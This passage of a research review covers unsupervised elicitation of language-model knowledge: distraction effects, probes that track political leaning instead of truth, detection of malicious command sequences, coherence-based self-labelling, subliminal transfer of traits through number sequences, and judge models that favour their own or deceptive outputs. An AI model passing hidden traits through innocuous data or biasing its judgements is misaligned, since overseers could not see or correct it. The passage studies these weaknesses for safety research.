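The researchers paired a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem, then added a distraction by attributing one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor in the prompt. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. Accuracy seems to depend more on how prominent a distraction is than on whether one is present.

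A clear instruction did not solve the problem. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the model's activity, but a similar combination failed on news comments, where most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content. A filter trained this way might sort messages by rudeness even though the company had asked about fraud.

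Unbalanced training data hurt performance on a security task. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or malicious, and the training data were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. A method's score was how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training data were safe, no method that used those data scored above 75%. Easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use them, scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance isn't always harmful, since on GSM8K, CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, though it did worse when every one was right.

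To test unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give every opinion a middling score. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. Ideally this would be near 100%, and a method that treated both kinds of claim alike would get 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

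Some methods failed this last test by learning to tell mathematics from politics, partly because the test mixes the two artificially. The political statements and the security task are more realistic. Combining several probes, or combining CCS with easy labels, sometimes helped, but not reliably on any of the three difficulties.

### Coherence as semi-supervised learning

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why a model can improve on its own labels at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model:

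χ = Σ log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

ICM uses a closely related measure, but predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. In one example, a model predicts which sauce somebody uses on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.30. The other 0.70 is split evenly among four combinations, with mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries. For the burger alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.30. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of only 0.175, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair.

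Like the cross-entropy loss, minus χ is a code length in bits. Qiu and colleagues use it to bound how far accuracy on labelled examples can be from accuracy on all of them. With N labelled examples, the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

This resembles the earlier generalisation bound, with the length of the description in place of the number of rules. Suppose the company has labels for 8,000 messages and δ is 0.05. The margin is 35 percentage points if a set of answers for all the messages takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 11 points if it takes 100 bits.

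Qiu and colleagues regard the whole process as semi-supervised, with pretraining as the source of supervision and the new questions as the unlabelled data. They prove that the closer the pretrained model is to the process that generates the correct answers, the higher the worst-case accuracy their method can guarantee. The proof covers a method that also uses labelled examples. It is only a conjecture that coherence alone, as in ICM, is enough when there is a suitable number of unlabelled questions.

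The theory fits the result with the poems about the sun, since the correct labels were improbable under the pretrained model. It also suggests a more worrying failure. If many texts repeat the same misconception, a set of answers that agrees with it may be more coherent than the set of true answers.

Searching harder for coherence can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, a billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%. The 45.9% figure overstates what the method can do, because it counts only the best round of each run.

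### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model's outputs can also influence another model in ways that a person reading them would miss. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program deletes any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining outputs and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

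The numbers differ slightly from those an ordinary model would write. Nief and colleagues cite a study in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the digits that the teacher and student would have predicted differently. Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers don't encode something that any model can learn.

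Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the rank of LoRA fine-tuning, which determines how many parameters it adds. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 added parameters instead of the original 16 million. The table shows how often a Qwen student's answers mentioned wolves after it trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned them. The training prompt identified the student as Qwen.

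| Name given to the student in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | 16.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

The preference was strong only at intermediate LoRA ranks and when the test repeated the training prompt. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters, and they never found it for dolphins or in Llama 3.1. They conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This conclusion is convincing for the small open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those models.

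The effect can be strong even though it is fragile. When the prompt called the Qwen student "ChatGPT" in both training and testing, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves at rank 8. Developers usually keep the same system prompt in training and use, so the match the effect needs may be common. These experiments used thousands of number sequences, which leave far more room for small differences than the labels "harmful" and "harmless" do, so they don't show whether such labels could pass on a trait.

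### Judges that favour their own outputs

A model that scores answers may also prefer text like its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The human judgements are needed to show bias, because a model can also rate its own answers highly when they are better. These models are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed.

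Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, along with deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A weak judge, with only 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers instead measured how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another. Because the judge was so small and its score measured only the probability it assigned to the text, a larger model asked whether each solution was correct might do better.

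Both biases complicate the comparison of the two Claude assistants. Claude 4 Opus's reward model may favour answers that a Claude model would choose, which would help the assistant trained on Claude's own labels. If Anthropic trained that reward model on similar human labels, it could just as well favour the other assistant. For chat, having people compare a sample of the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them would help show which assistant is better. For mathematics and code, checking the answers directly would be better.
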